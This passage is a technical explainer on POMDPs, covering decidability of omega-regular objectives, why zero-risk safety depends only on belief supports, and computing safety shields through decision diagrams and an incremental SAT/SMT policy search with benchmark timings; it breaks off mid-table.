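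In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) asked what changes if the policy has finite memory. Such a policy has a fixed, finite set of memory states. It chooses each action based on its current memory state, then updates that state using the action and the observation. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that every controller one could build has finite memory.

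| Objective | Probability one, any memory | Probability one, finite memory | Positive probability, any memory | Positive probability, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

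The contrast in the Büchi row appears even when the agent observes nothing. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) reports that it is decidable whether an automaton with a Büchi condition accepts some infinite word with probability one, but undecidable whether it accepts some infinite word with positive probability.

In the original tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, and an agent with unlimited memory can achieve a goal that an agent with finite memory cannot. The goal is to find the prize infinitely often but meet the tiger only finitely often. Before its k-th opening, the agent can listen until its chance of being wrong is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The expected number of meetings with the tiger is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent almost surely meets the tiger only finitely often. This strategy needs unlimited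 memory because the agent has to count ever higher. A policy with finite memory that keeps opening doors cannot push its chance of error towards zero, so it meets the tiger infinitely often.

The question becomes decidable when policies are restricted to finite memory, because the memory needed is bounded. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if any finite-memory policy meets a parity objective with probability one, some policy with at most 2^(3dn) memory states does too, where n is the number of POMDP states and d is the number of priorities. For ten POMDP states and two priorities, the limit is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸ memory states.

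Questions about exact probabilities have no such limit and remain undecidable. In the POMDP built from Rote's automaton, a policy that reaches the goal with probability above 1/7 only has to spell out one finite word and stop. Finite memory is enough for that, so restricting policies to finite memory excludes none of the policies on which the undecidability proof depends. However, no algorithm can compute a bound on the word's length from the POMDP.

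### Where belief supports give the wrong answer

Chatterjee and colleagues also found POMDPs with a coBüchi objective in which some finite-memory policy succeeds with probability one, but no policy that remembers only the belief support does. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which relying on the support leads to a wrong answer even though the agent has no real choice to make.

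The POMDP has two states and a single observation. The agent starts in q₀. At each step it may stay there or move to q₁, and once in q₁ it never leaves. The objective is to be outside q₁ from some point on. With probability one, the agent eventually moves to q₁ and fails the objective.

After the first step, the support stays {q₀, q₁}. The probability of q₀ tends to zero but is positive at every finite time. To judge the objective from supports alone, an algorithm must assign a priority to the set {q₀, q₁}. State q₀ has priority 2, and q₁ has a lower, odd priority. If the set takes the higher of the two, the algorithm reports that the agent succeeds with probability one.

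Taking the lower priority would correct this case but cause errors in others. Suppose the objective is instead to stay in q₁ from some point on, with priority 1 for q₀ and 2 for q₁. The agent succeeds almost surely, but the set's lower priority is 1, so the analysis reports failure. Belly and colleagues note that, depending on the priorities, either rule can wrongly report success or failure. Reach-avoid specifications do not have this problem, which is why a shield can rely on supports.

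### POMDPs that reveal their state

In the two-state example, the agent never learns which state it is in. Belly and colleagues studied what they call weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the agent almost surely learns its exact state infinitely often under every policy. A machine that keeps resetting at random times and signals each reset has this property.

The stronger condition, which later papers call "revealing", requires that after each step, whichever state the action leads to, the agent has a positive probability of receiving a signal that identifies that state. The tiger problem meets this condition if the agent has a 1% chance of seeing the tiger each time it listens, and if opening a door ends the game and shows the outcome. The agent can then keep listening until it sees the tiger, which takes a hundred attempts on average, and find the prize with probability one.

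For revealing POMDPs, analyzing belief supports gives correct answers about parity objectives if each support is assigned the highest priority among its states. Deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability one is then EXPTIME-complete instead of undecidable. Asadi and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent that can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one can also succeed with probability one, and that an algorithm can approximate the best success probability in exponential time. Revealing POMDPs always have optimal policies, unlike the POMDPs built from automata.

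In a weakly revealing POMDP, the agent may take a very long time to learn its state. Belly and colleagues construct a family of POMDPs with k + 2 states in which the agent cannot learn its state for about 2ᵏ steps, or about a million steps when there are 22 states.

The exact algorithm also did better than three standard deep reinforcement learning methods over 500 simulated runs of a revealing version of the tiger problem, even though the learning agents received the current support as input. But the agents had trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so this is weak evidence about what such methods could achieve.

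### POMDPs in which uncertainty cannot spread

Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) define another class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. An agent that knows its state therefore never loses track of it. More generally, the number of states in the support never increases.

The tiger problem qualifies if opening a door ends the game, since listening does not move the tiger. The four-cell corridor with reliable movement also qualifies until the agent reaches the goal. The version with unreliable movement does not, because an agent that tries to move right from cell 1 may stay there or reach cell 2, and the two cells look identical. The class also includes problems in which a robot sees its own position but does not know which of several possible buildings it is in.

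For these POMDPs, Fijalkow and colleagues can approximate the best probability of reaching the goal, which is impossible in general. Their algorithm explores a tree of beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value. As with the safety algorithm, plain exploration can leave some runs open forever, so they add three operations:

- Cut: if a state's probability falls below a small limit, remove it from the belief. The limit is ε/(2n) for a tolerance of ε.
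- Split: suppose the agent can stay within a group of supports for as long as it likes, and some observations there are more likely from some states than from others. By waiting, it can learn with near-certainty which kind of state it is in. The algorithm then continues as if the agent already knew.
- Exit: if the observations in such a group do not help to tell the states apart, waiting teaches the agent nothing, and only finitely many beliefs can arise. The algorithm compares all the ways of leaving the group and takes the best.

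In the tiger problem, the split happens immediately because the sounds depend on where the tiger is. The algorithm then solves the two cases separately. In each case, an agent that knew the tiger's location could find the prize with certainty, so the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. This value is correct even though no policy attains it.

The algorithm's worst-case running time is triply exponential in the size of the input. For example, 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) is already about 10⁷⁷ at n = 3. Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether a faster algorithm is possible, so for now the result shows that the problem is computable but little about whether it can be solved in practice.

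### Long-run averages

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (September 2026) extended the results on revealing POMDPs to long-run average reward in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. They prove that approximating the best average is EXPTIME-complete in this class. One application they describe is a system whose sensors sometimes report nothing but never report a wrong value.

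Earlier algorithms for long-run average reward relied on stronger assumptions about how beliefs evolve. The new one also covers cases where the best average depends on where the agent starts. A minimal example has two states that the agent always recognises and can never leave, one with reward 0 per step and the other with reward 1. The average is 0 or 1 depending on the starting state.

The algorithm first looks for groups of supports within which the agent can stay forever. Inside such a group, the best long-run average does not depend on the initial belief, because the agent eventually learns its exact state and can then steer to any state that another initial belief would have revealed. The delay does not affect the long-run average.

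The algorithm then changes the POMDP so that whenever the agent learns its exact state, it may commit to staying in the best group available there. If that group has an average of 0.8, committing leads to an artificial goal with probability 0.8 and to a dead end otherwise. The best probability of reaching the goal now equals the best long-run average, and the 2025 algorithm for revealing POMDPs can approximate it.

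The hardness proof starts from the question of whether a zero-risk policy exists, meaning one that avoids all bad states with probability one. It turns the bad states into traps with reward 0, gives every other state a reward of 1, and adds random restarts and random signals that reveal the state. If a zero-risk policy exists, the agent can earn 1 at every step. If none exists, each restart brings a new risk of entering a trap, so the agent almost surely ends up in one and its average reward is 0. Any estimate with an error below 1/2 would distinguish the two cases, so estimating the long-run average even roughly is at least as hard as deciding whether a zero-risk policy exists.

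## Why does zero-risk safety depend only on which states are possible?

Whether an agent can meet a reach-avoid or avoid-only specification depends only on its belief support, the set of states to which its belief assigns positive probability, and not on the exact probabilities. The proof takes a few lines, and the formal definition of a shield builds on this result.

### Beliefs with the same support

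A belief is winning if some policy meets the specification from it, and losing if none does. As Junges and colleagues state, two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing.

To prove this, fix any policy that maps histories to actions. Let p(s) be the probability that an agent following it from state s ever enters a bad state, and let g(s) be the probability that it reaches a goal. From a belief b, both probabilities are weighted averages:

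Pr(bad) = Σₛ b(s) · p(s) and Pr(goal) = Σₛ b(s) · g(s).

The probability of entering a bad state is zero exactly when p(s) = 0 for every state in the support, because no term of the sum is negative. The probability of reaching a goal is one exactly when g(s) = 1 for every state in the support, because a single smaller value would pull the average below one. Neither condition depends on how large b(s) is, as long as it is positive. A policy that wins from b therefore wins from every belief with the same support. (If the policy works from beliefs, it can keep updating them as if the run had started from b. The numbers will be wrong, but the proof still holds.)

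Probabilities between zero and one depend on how likely each state is, not only on which states are possible. In the tiger problem, each sound changes the chance of finding the prize behind a given door, although the set of possible states stays the same.

The proof also shows that a policy wins from a support exactly when it wins from every state in that support. Every nonempty subset of a winning support is therefore winning too. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) uses this property to save memory in games against an opponent by storing only the winning sets that aren't contained in larger ones, since these determine all the others.

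The union of two winning supports may be losing. In the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, an agent that knows where the tiger is can always win, but an agent that considers both positions possible can't, because each position requires opening a different door. The union is winning if a single policy wins from both supports.

### A finite MDP over supports

We can replace the infinite MDP over beliefs with a finite one whose states are the belief supports. An action leads from a support B to every nonempty support that the update rule gives for some observation. These transitions can have any positive probabilities. A support is bad if it contains a bad state.

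If each state has one fixed observation, all states in a support share that observation, and k states that share an observation have 2ᵏ − 1 possible supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes this growth as a limitation of shielding. Among the test problems of Junges and colleagues, a grid with 65 states but only 4 observations has about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, while a pursuit problem with 8,108 states and 4,172 observations has only about 4.4 × 10¹¹.

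This MDP is exact for avoid-only specifications. The backward algorithm for shields that observe the state also works with supports in place of states, and the supports that remain outside the unsafe set are winning. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) applies the same backward reasoning to histories up to a fixed length. If the agent can't guarantee safety for that long, no policy is safe forever.

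The MDP over supports can give the wrong answer about whether a goal will be reached. Suppose a robot is waiting for a lift that is either slow or broken. A slow lift arrives with probability 1/2 each minute, and a broken one never does. As long as no lift has come, the support is {slow, broken}. In the MDP over supports, every minute has a positive probability of leading to the goal, so the lift seems certain to arrive eventually. In the POMDP, a robot at a broken lift waits forever. Belly and colleagues give a POMDP with a single action that has the same mismatch.

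The remedy is to track the true state and the support together, as pairs (s, B) with s in B. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) uses such pairs, as did the earlier *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*. The agent's choices can depend only on B, but a proof that it reaches the goal has to cover every pair. The pair (broken, {slow, broken}) has no path to the goal, so the support {slow, broken} is losing. With n states there are at most n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, so the analysis remains finite.

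### Winning, deadlock-free and productive regions

A robot is in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. There is a wall to the left of cell 1 and a pit just past cell 4, in cell 5. The robot can move left, move right or dock. Its goal is to dock at the charger in cell 1, and docking in any other cell damages it. The bad states are being in the pit and being damaged. The four cells look the same to the robot, and it may start in any of them.

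Suppose for now that moves always work, except that moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot where it is. If the robot moves left three times, its support shrinks from {1, 2, 3, 4} to {1, 2, 3}, then to {1, 2} and finally to {1}, after which it can dock. So {1, 2, 3, 4} is winning, and so are its 14 smaller nonempty subsets.

The robot needs memory to do this, because its observation stays the same until it docks. A policy that used only the observation would choose actions with the same probabilities at every step until then. If it ever docked, it would therefore have a positive probability of docking at the first step, when the robot may be in the wrong cell.

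A region is a set of supports, and three properties of regions matter for shields:

- A region is winning if every support in it is winning. The maximal winning region contains all winning supports.
- A winning region is deadlock-free if every support in it has an action that can lead only to supports in the region.
- A deadlock-free winning region is productive if, from every state of every support in it, some finite path leads to a goal, using only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the region.

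In the corridor, the region containing only {2} is winning, but it isn't deadlock-free because moving left leads to {1}, moving right leads to {3}, and docking causes damage. The region with {2} and {3} is deadlock-free, because the robot can alternate between the two cells forever, but it isn't productive. Adding {1} and the goal makes it productive.

### What the shield allows

Let W be a winning region. In each support B of W, the shield allows the actions

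ν(B) = { a : every support that can follow B after action a is in W }.

For the corridor, we take W to be the maximal winning region. The robot may always move left. It may move right only if cell 4 is not in the support, and it may dock only if the support is {1}.

| Support | Left | Right | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| {1, 2, 3} | allowed | allowed | blocked |
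| {2, 3, 4} | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| {1, 2} | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| {1} | allowed | allowed | allowed |

If the robot starts in cell 1, docking at once would succeed, and moving right would be harmless. The shield blocks both actions because the robot might be in cell 4, where either would be a disaster. No shield that relies only on the robot's history could allow them in cell 1 while blocking them in cell 4, since the history is the same in both cases.

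With the maximal region, the shield blocks no more than it has to. Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) prove that a policy with any positive probability of taking a blocked action is not winning, because the action might lead to a losing support.

### Every policy that obeys the shield is safe

The agent starts in a support in W. Every allowed action leads to a support in W, so by induction the agent never leaves W. Its true state is always in its current support, and no support in W contains a bad state. The agent therefore never enters a bad state.

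The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, even if it acts at random, has learned something false about its rewards, or follows a policy designed to cause damage. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield for an avoid-only specification may block every action, which cannot happen in a deadlock-free region.

### Fair policies also reach the goal

A robot can obey the shield and still never charge, for example by moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2. But if the region is productive, the robot almost surely reaches the goal as long as it obeys the shield and its policy is fair, meaning that for some fixed ε > 0, it takes each allowed action with probability at least ε at every step.

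From every pair of state and support in the region, some path of allowed actions leads to a goal. A shortest path visits no pair twice, so it has at most N steps, where N is the number of pairs. Let q be the smallest positive probability with which an action leads to a particular next state and observation. At each step, the agent chooses the path's next action with probability at least ε, and the environment then follows the path with probability at least q. Within any N steps, the agent therefore reaches a goal with probability at least δ = (εq)ᴺ, whatever happened before. The probability that it fails in k successive blocks of N steps is at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

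In the corridor, a shielded robot that chooses uniformly at random among the allowed actions docks after 17 steps on average, while the best policy takes four. Without a shield, a robot that chooses uniformly at random among all three actions docks safely in about 24% of runs if each starting cell is equally likely.

The number of steps can be enormous in other problems. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a family of examples, one of which has 20 states. The agent enters one of four loops, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, without learning which one. At each step it either advances one state or goes back to the start, with equal probability. It can leave safely only from the last state of its loop. Since it doesn't know which loop it is in, it has to wait until it would be in the last state whichever loop it entered, which takes 209 successful moves in a row. Every winning policy needs more than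 10⁶⁰ steps on average.

Junges et al. and Carr et al. define fairness differently, requiring a policy to take every allowed action infinitely often in each support that recurs infinitely often. This doesn't quite guarantee that the agent almost surely reaches its goal. For example, an agent may face a door that is unlocked every other second, without knowing whether those are the even or the odd seconds. Even when unlocked, the door opens on only half of all pushes, so failed pushes never rule out either possibility. An agent that pushes in every even second and waits in every odd one takes both actions infinitely often, but it never gets through if the door is unlocked only in odd seconds. An agent that flips a coin each second to decide whether to push gets through almost surely.

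Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they randomise over all actions. Under the stricter definition of fairness, such a policy is fair only if no allowed action's probability approaches zero. After learning, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value remains safe under the shield but may never reach the goal.

### Why a smaller region is enough

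Neither proof requires W to be maximal. Any productive subset of the maximal winning region that contains the agent's initial support gives a shield with both guarantees. This is useful because even deciding whether a single support is winning is EXPTIME-complete. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses productive subsets as shields inside a planner.

Such a shield is conservative, meaning that its only errors are to block safe actions. It allows an action only if every support that can follow is in the smaller region. Those supports are also in the maximal region, so the maximal shield allows the action too.

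For example, the four supports {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1}, together with the goal, form a productive region. The resulting shield blocks every move to the right, because a move to the right never leads to one of these four supports. With this shield, a robot that acts at random docks after 5 steps on average instead of 17, but the shield would hurt a robot that could earn a reward by exploring the corridor before it docks.

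There are two simple ways to enlarge a productive region:

- Add every nonempty subset of its supports. A smaller support can lead only to subsets of what the larger one leads to, so the same actions keep the agent in the region and the same paths lead to the goal. In the corridor, this restores the maximal region.
- Combine it with another productive region. Actions that keep the agent in either region also keep it in their union.

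Junges and colleagues' definition of "productive" requires a path to the goal from each support, but not from each state in it. This makes no difference for the maximal region, but the definition can be too weak for smaller ones. Suppose the robot at the lift can also take the stairs, which lead to a landing and from there to the goal. The support {slow, broken} is now winning. A region that contains this support and the goal, but not the landing, satisfies the definition because waiting keeps the robot in the region and might bring the lift. But the shield blocks the stairs because the landing is outside the region, so the robot waits forever if the lift is broken. The algorithm of Junges and colleagues avoids this problem by searching for a path from every state.

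### When moves can fail

Now suppose that each move in the corridor fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it was without any sign that the move failed. If the robot moves left from {1, 2, 3, 4}, its new support is again {1, 2, 3, 4}, because it may have started in cell 4 and stayed there. In any support, the rightmost cell remains possible after a move to the left. A support that contains cell 2, 3 or 4 can therefore never shrink to {1}, the only support in which docking is safe.

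The maximal reach-avoid region now consists of {1} and the goal. A robot that knows it is in cell 1 may dock or push against the wall, but it may no longer move right, since its support would become {1, 2} and it could never safely dock again. A robot that starts with the support {1, 2, 3, 4} is outside the region, so no reach-avoid shield can help it.

This shield can block an action even when the risk is tiny. If each starting cell is equally likely, the probability that the robot is not in cell 1 after ten moves to the left is about one in ten million, but docking would still violate the specification.

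The avoid-only specification is unaffected, because a robot that keeps moving left never falls into the pit or docks in the wrong place. All 15 supports are still winning, and the rules in the table still apply. From {1, 2, 3, 4}, the shield allows only moving left, which leaves the support unchanged, so the robot stays safe forever but never charges. The avoid-only shield also lets a robot in cell 1 move right, and the robot then loses its chance to dock.

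### Adding a sensor

A sensor that detects the wall can restore the region. Suppose it gives a signal only in cell 1. Before docking, the possible supports are then {1} and the seven nonempty subsets of {2, 3, 4}, and all eight are winning. The robot moves left until it receives the signal, then docks. From cell 4, it needs 3.3 moves on average to reach cell 1, and an endless run of failures has probability zero. The shield again allows a robot in cell 1 to move right, because the robot can find its way back.

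The sensor is still useful if it misses the wall half the time, because the robot can keep moving left until a signal comes, and that signal proves that the robot is in cell 1. But if the sensor can also give a false signal in cell 2, even once in a million readings, then cell 2 remains possible after every signal, and the reach-avoid region shrinks back to {1} and the goal.

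## How is a shield computed when the full safe region is out of reach?

A shield needs a productive winning region that contains the agent's initial support, but the region doesn't have to be maximal. Junges and colleagues compared three ways to compute one. Model checking with decision diagrams analyses all belief supports at once. A one-shot search looks for a single simple policy that wins from the initial support. Their own incremental search finds one simple policy after another and collects the supports from which these policies win. Only this method finished on all 12 test problems.

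### Analysing every support with decision diagrams

The most direct method solves the finite MDP whose states are the belief supports. A program can't list 10¹⁷ supports, so Junges and colleagues store sets of supports as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent a set of bit strings by merging the parts they have in common. For example, the set of 65-bit strings that begin with a 1 has 2⁶⁴ members, but its diagram tests only the first bit. The method works well when the sets have a regular structure like this.

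Each support becomes a string with one bit per POMDP state. To keep the rules short, the encoding splits every transition into two steps:

1. The agent takes an action, and the model picks an observation that could follow from some state in the support.
2. The bit for each state s′ becomes 1 if s′ has that observation and the action can lead to s′ from a state in the old support. Otherwise it becomes 0.

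In the second step, each bit has its own simple rule. A single placeholder stands for all positive probabilities, which keeps the diagrams smaller. The model checker Storm, which verifies probabilistic systems, then computes the region.

Junges and colleagues call the result the maximal winning region. For reach-avoid specifications it is in general only an upper bound, because an analysis of supports alone can count a losing support as winning, as it did for the robot at the broken lift, but never excludes a winning one.

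### Searching for one simple policy

Worst-case problems require policies with exponential memory, but many practical problems have much simpler solutions. This motivated the one-shot method in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015). The method starts with memoryless policies, which choose actions based only on the latest observation. Deciding whether a memoryless policy can win is NP-complete, so one can translate the question into Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

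In the version that Junges and colleagues use, the formula has three kinds of variables:

- A(z, a) is true if the policy may take action a when it observes z.
- C(s) is true for every state s that the policy may reach.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy can get from s to a goal in at most j steps.

For a chosen maximum path length k, the formula combines these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
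|---|---|
| C(s) for every s in the initial support | The policy has to win from all of these states |
| A(z, a₁) ∨ A(z, a₂) ∨ … for every observation z | The policy always has an action |
| C(s) ∧ A(obs(s), a) → C(s′) for every s′ that can follow s under a | The reached states are closed under the policy's transitions |
| ¬C(s) for every bad state s | The policy never reaches a bad state |
| C(s) → P(s, k) | Every reached state has a path to a goal |
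| P(s, j) ↔ some a and s′ satisfy A(obs(s), a) ∧ P(s′, j−1), where s′ can follow s under a | A path of j steps starts with one step towards a path of j − 1 steps |

Here obs(s) is the observation in state s. Only goal states satisfy P(s, 0), and the last two constraints apply to states that are neither goal states nor bad states.

The formula records which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them. The frequencies don't matter as long as they are fixed and positive, by the same argument as for fair policies.

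If the formula has no solution when k equals the number of states, no memoryless policy wins. Smaller values of k give shorter formulas and are often enough to find a policy, so a program can start with a small k and increase it. To find policies with memory, the method pairs each POMDP state with each memory state and searches the larger model the same way.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared their SAT-based method with a solver that builds the MDP over supports explicitly. In their Hallway problems, a robot starts in an unknown cell of a grid and sees only which sides of its cell are blocked. Two memory states are enough to reach the goal without entering a trap. On the smallest grid, with 3,573 states, the SAT solver took 0.6 seconds and the explicit solver took 129. The explicit solver exceeded the 30-minute limit on all larger grids, while the SAT solver handled up to 39,273 states,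 taking 19 minutes on the largest grid it solved. The advantage was smaller on a set of rock-sampling problems, where the SAT solver took 79 seconds on the largest problem and the explicit solver took 197. These times exclude generating the formulas and choosing k. The researchers chose k for the Hallway problems by inspecting each one.

Another drawback for shielding is that the method returns one policy for one initial support. A shield that permits little beyond this policy may keep the agent out of large parts of its environment.

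### Known policies as shortcuts

The incremental search of Junges and colleagues reuses each policy it finds. They illustrate this with the maze introduced earlier, whose cells are numbered as follows:

```
 1    2    3    4    5
 6         7         8
 9        10        11
```

Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike to the agent, and so do cells 2 and 4.

No memoryless policy wins from {6, 8}. Moving south from either cell leads to a bad state, so the policy must always go north on the observation they share. Cell 7 has the same observation, so the policy also goes north there, but the only way to the goal is south from cell 7.

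But there is a memoryless policy, call it σ, that wins from cells 1 and 5:

- In cell 1 go east, and in cell 5 go west.
- In cells 2 and 4 go east or west at random.
- In cell 3 go south.
- In any cell that looks like 6, 7 or 8, go south.

The last rule is safe because, from these cells, σ never enters cell 6 or 8. The random choice is necessary because an agent that started in cell 5 and always went east in cells 2 and 4 would move back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever.

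The policy σ wins from cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10. Because the same policy works in all of them, it also wins when the agent does not know which one it is in. This gives eight winning supports: {2, 4} and the seven single cells.

The search now adds an action called "follow σ" to the maze, which leads straight to a goal from the seven cells where σ wins and to a bad state from anywhere else. This doesn't change which supports are winning, since the agent could have followed σ anyway. But it makes {6, 8} easy to win from, because the agent can go north and then use "follow σ" in cell 1 or 5. If the policy also uses "follow σ" in cell 3, it wins from {6, 7, 8}. The region now contains all 14 supports without a bad state, so it is maximal.

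The combined policy is no longer memoryless, because it goes north in cell 7 before taking the shortcut and south afterwards. The shortcut provides this memory without enlarging the model.

### Acting once before taking a shortcut

A shortcut that works like an ordinary action is not enough if the agent must take another action first and its observation doesn't change. In the four-cell corridor with reliable moves, all the cells look alike. The search first finds the policy "dock", which wins only from {1}. To win from {1, 2}, the robot must move left and then follow this policy. A memoryless policy can't do this, because it might dock before moving.

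Junges and colleagues therefore let a policy take one action and then follow a stored policy, even if the observation is the same. They add these variables to the formula:

- F(z) is true if the agent, after its next action on observation z, switches to a stored policy.
- D(s) is true if the agent may be in state s when it starts to follow a stored policy.
- I(z) is the number of the stored support whose policy it follows if it observes z at that moment.

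If F(z) is true, D must hold in every state the chosen actions can lead to. If D(s) is true, s must belong to the stored support numbered I(obs(s)), since the stored policy might fail from any other state.

The new formula also doesn't need the maximum path length k. It replaces the variables P(s, j) with a real number R(s) for each state. Every reached state that isn't a goal must have a permitted action that can lead to a state with a lower number, unless the agent is about to switch to a stored policy. Because there are finitely many states, a path along which the numbers keep falling must end, either at a goal or at a switch to a stored policy. Comparing the numbers requires an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other theories.

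In the corridor, the search can now grow its region from {1} to {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3} and finally {1, 2, 3, 4}. The one-shot method would need four memory states to count the moves. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would need 100 memory states, and so a model 100 times as large, while the incremental search would need about 100 rounds on the original model.

### The incremental algorithm

For each observation z, the algorithm keeps a list Win(z) of sets of states. A support counts as part of the region if it is a subset of a set on the list, so the list needs only the largest sets. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

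```
for each observation z:
    Win(z) ← the set of goal states with observation z
Win ← GraphCheck(Win)

repeat:
    ask the solver for a policy σ that wins from some support
        outside Win (σ may use stored policies as shortcuts)
    if there is no such policy: return Win

    while the solver can make σ win from more states
            without changing the actions that made it new:
        extend σ

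    for each observation z:
        add the set { s : C(s) is true and obs(s) = z } to Win(z)
    Win ← GraphCheck(Win)
```

To ensure progress, the formula requires that for some observation z, no single set in Win(z) contains every state with C(s) true. The inner loop gets as much as possible out of each policy before the next round, which saves work. Most of the formula stays the same between rounds, so the solver can keep that part.

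GraphCheck extends the region without calling the solver. It first treats the POMDP as an ordinary MDP, in which the agent can see its state. If every policy carries some risk from a state in the MDP, no policy can be safe from that state under partial observability. If every policy is certain to reach a goal from a state, that state can count as a goal. GraphCheck also searches for observations where one action leads from every matching state into the region, and adds the set of all states with that observation.

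### Why the search can stop at any time

Junges and colleagues prove that Win is a productive winning region after every round. Suppose the agent's support is in Win and the agent follows the policy that justified adding that support. The constraints ensure that, for each possible next state, either this policy covers it or a stored policy takes over there, so the next support is also in Win. From every state, the falling numbers and the shortcuts together give a path to a goal.

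An engineer can stop the search after any round and use the current region as a conservative shield. Further rounds can only add to the actions the shield permits.

### Why the search may end too early

When the solver finds no new policy, the region may still be incomplete. Suppose a lock opens only if the agent presses a button and then pulls a lever. Pulling first or pressing twice sets off an alarm, which is a bad state. Each correct attempt opens the lock with probability 1/2 and otherwise resets it. The agent's observation doesn't change until the lock opens. An agent that alternates between pressing and pulling will almost surely open the lock without setting off the alarm.

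The incremental search does not find this policy. A policy based on the observation would have to permit both actions every time, which could set off the alarm. Acting once and then switching to a stored policy also fails, because pressing leads to a support that is not yet in the region and pulling may lead back to the start.

The search finds every support from which some action is certain to lead into the region found so far. By repeating this step, it also finds every support from which some policy is certain to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. It misses only supports where the agent may have to keep trying, as with the lock, and needs memory while it does so.

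One extra bit of memory solves the lock problem. The model doubles in size, and the policy presses in one memory state and pulls in the other. Adding memory until no winning support is missing makes the search complete, but the number of memory states needed can grow exponentially. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* by van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) gives a family of problems where this happens. There are 2n hypotheses in n pairs. The agent first receives n clues, each of which rules out one hypothesis of a pair, and then has n guesses for the n that remain. It must remember every clue, which takes at least 2ⁿ memory states. For n = 30, that is more than a billion, although the POMDP has only about 7,200 states.

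Other algorithms start with a region that is too large and shrink it to the maximal one. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) describes one for a subclass of POMDPs. The algorithm repeatedly removes losing supports, and every action that could lead to them, until only winning supports remain. To do this, it must show that no policy wins from the supports it removes. Junges and colleagues avoid this step because the number of candidate policies is doubly exponential. The shrinking region also can't serve as a shield until the algorithm finishes, because it may still contain losing supports.

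### Results on six grid problems

Junges and colleagues tested the methods on two instances of each of six problems, using one core of a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory:

- **Rocks:** Each of two rocks is either valuable or dangerous. A robot can find out which by sensing from a neighbouring cell, and it has to bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone.
- **Refuel:** A rover crosses the grid with a limited battery and noisy readings of its position and charge.
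- **Evade:** A robot has to reach its destination without being caught by a faster pursuer. It sees only nearby cells unless it spends a turn scanning the grid.
- **Intercept:** A robot has to meet another agent before that agent leaves through one of two exits.
- **Avoid:** A robot has to keep its distance from patrols that follow known routes at uncertain speeds.
- **Obstacle:** A robot with an uncertain starting position and unreliable movement has to find the exit. It observes only whether it is at a trap or the exit.

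The next table gives the running times in seconds. The first number after each name is the grid size, and the second, if there is one, is the battery capacity or the range of vision. In the last column, the search ran until it found no new policy.

| Instance | States | Decision diagrams | One-shot, best settings | Incremental, first winning policy | Incremental, run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
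| Rocks 4 | 331 | 400 | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| Rocks 6 | 816 | Over time | Over time | 226 | 753 |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 270 | 219 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Refuel 7, 7 | 302 | Out of memory | <1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evade 6, 2 | 4,232 | Over time | 12 | 49 | 142 |
| Evade 7, 2 | 8,108 | Over time | 270 | 576 | 613 |
| Avoid 6, 3 | 5,976 | Over time | 22 | 10 | 167 |
| Avoid 7, 4 | 13,021 | Over time | 53 | 40 | 745 |
| Intercept 7, 1 | 4,705 | Over time | 8 | 11 | 116 |
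| Intercept 7, 2 | 4,705 | Over time | 1 | 2 | 86 |
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 6 | 1 | <1 | 2 |
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | Out of memory | 195 | <1 | 30 |

Decision diagrams succeeded on only three instances. They ran out of memory on a 65-state problem that the incremental search solved in 30 seconds.

The one-shot method did well on some problems and was clearly faster on Evade, but its reported times exclude the time spent choosing its settings. Unlike the incremental search, it needs settings for k and the amount of memory. The researchers tried different combinations by hand and reported the best one. The best k ranges from 10 to 50, and while some instances need no memory, Obstacle 6 needs six memory states. With two memory states and k = 30 throughout, the method solved only 4 of the 12 instances.

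A user who wants only one winning policy can stop early, but a shield benefits from a larger region. This table shows roughly how many supports the region contains at each point:

| Instance | All supports | Region at the first winning policy | Region at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
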